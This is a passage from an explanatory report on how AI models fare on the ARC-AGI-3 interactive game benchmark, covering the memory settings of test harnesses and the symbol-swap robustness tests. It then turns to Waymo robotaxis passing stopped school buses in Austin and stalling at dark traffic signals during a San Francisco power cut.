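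The remaining error was winning a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions using the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The game is about matching shapes and pushing them, but the first level was easy enough to win with the wrong theory. On the second level, the model relied on this theory even more and never recovered. This is a new form of a problem in several earlier tests, where a right answer hid a wrong method.

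The two models also tended to make different mistakes. Opus 4.7 tended to commit early to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 more often mentioned the right idea but did not act on it. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but went on considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

The evidence on GPT-5.5 has two weaknesses, however. The model does not normally reveal its reasoning, so ARC Prize reran it in a special mode that prompted it to describe its thinking. ARC Prize also does not report how often each error occurred.

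### From under 1% to 62.7%

Scores on the private games rose quickly over the next few months. The table shows results under ARC Prize's standard test conditions.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

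The squared formula explains only part of the steepness. A model that finished every level could go from 7.8% to 62.7% by using about 65% fewer actions, which would still be a large improvement within two months. The models also finished games that no model had finished before. Opus 5 solved five such games, four of them at least as efficiently as the human figure.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote the rules of each game as short logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking the position. The two models in the earlier study had failed to do something close to this. Opus 5 had already done something similar when it worked out equations for reflections. In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* still called Astra's results record-breaking, and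 no higher score under the standard conditions seems to have appeared since.

A system can be efficient in actions and still be expensive to run. Astra's run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 to $16 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they solved it. Astra cost more when it reasoned less per action, because it needed more actions. At medium effort, it scored 38.6% and the run cost $48,090.

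### Missing memory or missing ability

In July 2026, OpenAI disputed what the scores measured. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol received its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. If each cell takes one character, a picture takes 4,096, so the record held at most about the last 42 pictures.

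OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning, and it replaced the oldest part of a long record with a summary, which it calls *compaction*. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. (Some reports set the 38.3% against Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned that on the harder private games.)

ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts long records. The next table compares scores with a simpler harness and a more elaborate one. Opus 4.6's scores come from an experiment with a harness built by a team at Duke University.

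| Model | Games | Plain set-up | Added memory or tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Private | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | One game, TR87 | 0% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | One game, BP35 | 0% | 0% |

Astra's result is the most informative, because the model, the games and the amount of reasoning effort were the same with both harnesses. Nearly all of its failures with the Standard harness must have come from losing its earlier thoughts, since it could solve the games when it kept them. From medium to maximum effort, Astra's score rose from 38.6% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, but stayed between 98% and 100% with the harness that kept its reasoning. Perhaps the extra effort with the Standard harness went into redoing lost reasoning, although the scores with the other harness had little room to rise.

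Even with its reasoning kept, Sol lost more than half of the available points on the easier public games, so memory was only part of the problem. It could have played correctly but inefficiently, or failed to understand some of the games at all.

The Duke harness lets a model write Python code to search and process the record of its own moves. Its makers developed it on three public games, without access to the rest of the public set. Neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three that *ARC-AGI-3* names, so the harness helped on one unfamiliar game, TR87, but not on another, BP35. The paper instead presents this contrast as evidence that such harnesses work on games their makers have seen and fail on others. Opus 4.6 evidently had the ability TR87 required but lacked a way to use it. Better access to its history did not help on BP35, so there it probably lacked something else, such as a way to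 discover what the game was about.

These results also suggest that forgetting may explain some of the failures in the study of 160 games. A model that forgets its reasoning after each move might well keep returning to Tetris and Pong, as GPT-5.5 did, because it can't remember why it rejected them. Forgetting is a less obvious explanation for Opus 4.7, which held on to its theories for too long. Still, it could have kept a brief note that clicking teleports the character after losing the observations that might have corrected it. ARC Prize could test this explanation by repeating the study with the models' reasoning kept between moves.

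Chollet thinks it is fair to give a model this kind of memory, provided the settings are general and not made for the test. He told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but that this is acceptable if the settings and costs are reported. Live Science reports harsher views from researchers, who point out that rival developers cannot use the Provider Adapter harness and say that Astra's record depended on tuned prompts. But as ARC Prize describes it, the harness adds memory and nothing specific to the games. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning kept, so deleting that reasoning puts them in an unfamiliar situation.

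The Standard score remains useful for comparing companies, and it measures how well a model decides what to write down. A person with amnesia could play these games with a good notebook, but it would be odd to conclude from their results that they couldn't reason.

Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with a general-purpose harness that includes file storage and simple tools, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The higher figure is Strands Agents' own, and the comparison is valid only if both runs used the private games. ARC Prize can demonstrate a perfect score on the public games just by replaying human moves. Extra tools do not always help. ARC Prize reports that one of three teams to win an early prize in its 2026 competition got its best result after switching off all its additional components. The team also found that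 results on the public games were a poor guide to results on the private ones.

### Practice on a kind of game

The formula counts a system's actions in the new game but not its practice beforehand. A company could train a model on a million similar games, for example by reinforcement learning, with no penalty to its score, whereas under Chollet's original idea that training would count. ARC Prize tries to discount specially prepared systems on its official leaderboard, but it cannot inspect what a company trained on.

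The timing makes this a serious possibility. Models released at launch or soon after scored around half a percent, and the large gains came from models that companies finished after the format was public. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to better reasoning. The Decoder suggests Anthropic may have trained the model on similar games, but the company has not explained the gain.

Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Guanghan Ning's *Witness*, a private collection of interactive puzzle games that resemble ARC Prize's but come from a different source. That was about level with two other models, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

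Nobody can infer the rules of a game from its opening picture unless they have seen similar games. So Opus 5 was doing much the same as GPT-5.5 did when it guessed Breakout, except that Opus 5 guessed right. Ning thinks this is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on a particular genre of games, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used. The comparison with Opus 4.8 also uses only one game, which is a small sample, and the smaller overall gain might just mean that Witness is harder to improve on.

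Even so, memorization cannot explain the scores on the private games. Their rules differ from those of the public games, and ARC Prize rejected games that random play could win more than once in 10,000 attempts. A system with a high score must discover most of the rules as it plays. It may have learned from practice how to do this in games on a coloured grid, by trying each key, watching what moves, and expecting the next level to add one more rule. This skill is useful, and people bring a version of it from other video games, but it is narrower than an ability to adapt to anything new.

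### The same puzzle in other symbols

A system that has learned a format should do worse when the format changes. Ma, Ma and colleagues tested this in *A²RBench* (May 2026). They had language models write abstract puzzles, starting from 20 rules taken from ARC, and tested 14 models on 1,054 of them. For the puzzles whose rules depend only on structure, they then replaced every symbol with another, such as "0" with "a" and "1" with "b", which leaves the rule unchanged. The table shows the accuracy of five models.

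| Model | Original symbols | New symbols |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.2% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.5% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.1% | 21.9% |

GPT-5 fell from first of the five to fourth, apparently because it had solved many of the puzzles partly through familiar symbols. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy hardly fell, so not all language models depend on familiar symbols. GPT-5.2, a later model from the same company, was less accurate than GPT-5 on the original puzzles but more accurate on the altered ones, which tests in the familiar format alone would not have shown.

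On a smaller selection, people got 68.5% right and the best model 39.8%. Both figures may be low because some puzzles have more than one reasonable answer. Ma and colleagues required each rule to have a second program that exactly reverses it, which ensures that the rule never gives the same output for two inputs. They offer a proof that this also guarantees a unique solution, but the examples could still fit more than one rule.

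One of their own puzzles rearranges a list of n items by moving the item at position i to position i × k mod n, where k is the smallest number above 1 that has no common factor with n. For lists of 4, 8, 10 or 14 items, k is always 3. A solver who saw only such lists would reasonably conclude that the rule is to multiply by 3. That solver would get a list of 7 items wrong, because k is then 2.

All the models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, so its results don't show whether Opus 5 and Astra have learned a particular format. ARC Prize could test this by making a similar change to the private games. It might renumber the colours, use a grid of hexagons or describe each scene in words, while keeping the rules the same, and measure how many more actions people and models need. If Astra needed no more extra actions than people did, the case for general adaptation would be much stronger.

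ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. It points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. Once a model has learned what a key does, it can usually count on the key doing the same thing in the same situation. The games also don't advance until the player moves, so a model has unlimited time to think between moves.

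## Robotaxis at stopped school buses and dark traffic lights

A driverless car has to choose while the traffic around it keeps moving, unlike a player of the ARC-AGI games. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters story published by Cyprus Mail, puts the company's fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles. Software drives the cars, but it can send questions to remote staff, who reply with information or advice.

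In the second half of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. That December, some of its cars in San Francisco blocked intersections during a power cut. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from Waymo.

### School buses in Austin

All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the bus's side. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into an incident in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car that came out of a side street, stopped for the bus, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side while students were getting off.

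The Austin school district counted 19 similar cases on its buses' cameras between the start of the school year in August and November 20, or about 1.5 a week. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), describes a car that drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were running, and Waymo refused.

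Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep a car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release that most cars received in mid-September changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

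The features for priority vehicles existed before the fault, but started to cause violations when another part of the software began sending them different predictions. This resembles a distribution shift inside the system, since the streets were the same but the inputs to one component had changed.

Waymo installed a fix in all the affected cars between November 5 and 17, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It linked the fault to 12 citations and no collisions. The table shows how the Austin count changed over time.

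| Date | Violations or tickets since August 2025 |
|---|---|
| November 20, 2025 | 19 |
| December 1, 2025 | 20 |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 |
| Early March 2026 | 25 |

The recall report does not explain at least seven of the first 19 violations, so there may have been more than one cause from the beginning. After November 20, the violation rate fell from 1.5 a week to about 0.7 over the next eight weeks, or about 1 a week excluding school holidays. A change that small could be chance. But Waymo received only one more ticket by early March, which makes a real improvement likely if its cars were meeting about as many buses as before. The November correction may not account for all of the improvement, because Waymo also collected data on the district's buses in December (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

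One of the later violations had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus.

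In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, also a Reuters story, most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Both statements can be true, because a car can pass a stopped bus without being cited, and the incidents may have happened before March.

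NHTSA's statement is also consistent with the correction having reduced the rate of incidents. If its count runs to the autumn of 2026, the period after the correction contains about three times as many school weeks as the period before, so most of the incidents would fall in the later period even if the correction had halved the weekly rate. The total number of incidents would help in judging the correction's effect, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, reports that NHTSA marked the total as confidential.

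### Detecting an unfamiliar situation and asking a person

The January car followed a common strategy for unfamiliar inputs, detecting them and deferring to a person. The software scores how uncertain or unusual a situation is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the car slows down, stops or sends a question. The score might come from the probability the software gives its own best answer, from disagreement between several networks, or from the distance between the new input and the training data.

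A low threshold for asking staff catches more mistakes but also produces more unnecessary questions. Suppose, for illustration, that the software would handle one situation in 10,000 wrongly, and that a detector flags 90% of those situations and 1% of all others. In a million situations, the detector would flag 90 of the 100 that the software would get wrong, along with about 10,000 that it would handle correctly. Fewer than one question in a hundred would then concern a real mistake, and staff who almost always confirm what the car was going to do may stop looking carefully. Nobody has shown that this is why the agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer.

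Deferral also depends on the software detecting that something is wrong. In the fault described in the recall report, the software reached a definite but false conclusion about an ordinary scene, and the report mentions no question to remote staff. A detector for strange objects would have found little, since school buses are common. Language models have a similar weakness when they answer a flawed mathematics problem without detecting the flaw.

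A car can detect a hazard correctly and still respond too weakly. In May 2026, Waymo filed another recall because its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car that detected a potentially impassable flooded lane might slow down but not stop.

### Many cars asking at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that affected about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars should treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm its decision first. Waymo introduced these checks when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, the requests arrived faster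 than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road.

Waymo later told city officials that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for its whole fleet. A simple model shows how a staff of roughly that size can be more than enough on an ordinary day and far too small in a power cut. Suppose N cars each drive for an average of D minutes between requests, then wait W minutes for an agent, who takes S minutes to answer. The cars then send N / (D + W + S) requests a minute. If c agents are all busy, they answer c / S requests a minute. In a steady state the two rates are equal, so:

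W = N · S / c − D − S

The numbers that follow are illustrative. A fleet of 800 cars has 50 available agents, and each answer takes one minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request about every 160 minutes, so the fleet sends about five a minute and keeps about five agents busy. If the cars' requests are independent, 50 will practically never arrive in the same minute by chance.

In a power cut, all the cars meet dark signals at the same time. If each car now sends a request after eight minutes of driving, the agents at first receive about 100 requests a minute but can answer only 50. The queue grows until enough cars are waiting that new requests fall to 50 a minute. By the formula, each car then waits 800/50 − 8 − 1 = 7 minutes per request, and about 350 cars are waiting at any moment.

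Halving the requests would almost eliminate the queue, because 800 cars would then send about 47 a minute. Handling the original number would take 89 agents instead of 50. Waymo chose to reduce the requests by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This makes a backlog less likely, but it also removes a check on the software's judgement.

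The real delays may have been longer than in the model, which assumes that waiting cars do not block each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith observes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. He also suggests that a poor system for assigning requests could make delays spiral.

Lost connections may have contributed too. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that mobile service failed and that cars lost contact with the company. Waymo's account does not mention this. If many cars lost contact, more staff would not have helped them.

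Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, while CBS News gives 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. These figures imply a failure rate below 1%, but people may not have reported every stopped car. Waymo refused to tell the state regulator how many had stalled and called the number a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). Even a low rate can cause serious disruption, because one stopped car can block an intersection. SFist also quotes city supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who told the broadcaster KQED that stalled cars had got in the way of emergency vehicles trying to reach the substation where the fire started.

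### Patches, restrictions and simulated scenes

Waymo first responded to both problems with a software patch, which can reach every car within days, whereas human drivers have to learn one by one. But the fault behind the school bus violations had also spread through the fleet in a software update, and correcting it in every car took about eight weeks from the first known incident. A patch also fixes only the cause that engineers have identified. Similarly, KataGo's developers trained it on known ring attacks, but new variants still beat it.

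Another response is to keep cars away from situations they can't yet handle. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix for flooded roads. Regulators can impose such limits too. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped driving on the state's freeways in November 2026 after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Restrictions prevent mistakes but don't improve the software, and they don't help if something unfamiliar happens on a permitted street.

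Simulation lets engineers test rare events before cars encounter them on the road. They can place a school bus on a virtual street, vary the light, the traffic and the children's movements, and run each new software release through thousands of versions. It also matters that they vary how the car reaches the scene, since the Manhattan route models failed after a few detours to ordinary intersections. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates driving scenes and builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive environments. Such a generator can produce events that Waymo's cars have never recorded. However, the people in a realistic-looking scene can behave unrealistically, and somebody still has to think of each situation to test.

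The two Waymo cases call for different simulations. Replaying ordinary school bus stops with the new release might have exposed the priority-vehicle fault if the test required the car to stay stopped until the bus switched off its signals. Simulating one car at one dark signal would probably have revealed no problem, since Waymo's cars crossed thousands of dark signals. To find the backlog, engineers would have had to simulate hundreds of cars together with the remote staff and the phone network.

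### Fewer crashes and repeated violations

Waymo says its cars have a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and a twelfth as many that injure pedestrians. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* quotes both figures from a company spokesperson. Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano published a similar comparison in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles. The differences are large, but both comparisons come from the company, and the researchers' result depends on how they estimate the human crash rate on similar roads, including crashes that nobody reports. Deaths are harder to compare because American roads have only a little over one per 100 million miles, and Waymo's cars didn't pass that distance until July 2025.

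These figures can be right even though the cars kept passing school buses, because passing a bus without hitting anyone does not count as a crash. Neither does blocking an ambulance, as one car did after a shooting in Austin in March 2026. The Texas Tribune reports that Austin has recorded 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including collisions, near misses and blocked traffic.

The school district's comparison with human drivers has a different flaw, which is that it treats Waymo's whole fleet as one driver. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that about 98% of those ticketed for passing a bus in the first semester did not get a second ticket. Travis Pickford of the district's police concluded that the Waymo cars "were not learning". Waymo's fleet meets far more school buses than any one person does, so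 even a very careful driver with that many encounters would probably get several tickets. The district had issued more than 7,000 tickets in total, 24 of them to Waymo.

Waymo claims its cars do better than human drivers around school buses and, in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, mentions thousands of encounters a week. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus, but Waymo doesn't give that rate for its cars or for human drivers, so outsiders can't check the claim.

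### Which behaviour was learned

Outsiders do not know which parts of this behaviour Waymo's software learned from data and which engineers programmed. The recall report refers to a changed "method for predicting the intended behavior of other agents", which may well be a trained network, but the report does not specify. Engineers may have written the rule about priority vehicles by hand. The failure could therefore have come from a network given inputs unlike its training data, or from a programmed rule that gave too much weight to a prediction.

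The power cut is even weaker evidence about learning. Waymo describes the confirmation checks as a protocol it established, and its cars were designed to handle dark signals, but more of them met dark signals at once than the design allowed for. The incidents show that the service as a whole could fail under unusual conditions, but they cannot show that its networks were matching patterns or lacked a general procedure for driving.

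The National Transportation Safety Board may be able to say more about the school bus incidents. It began investigating them in January 2026 and expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months.
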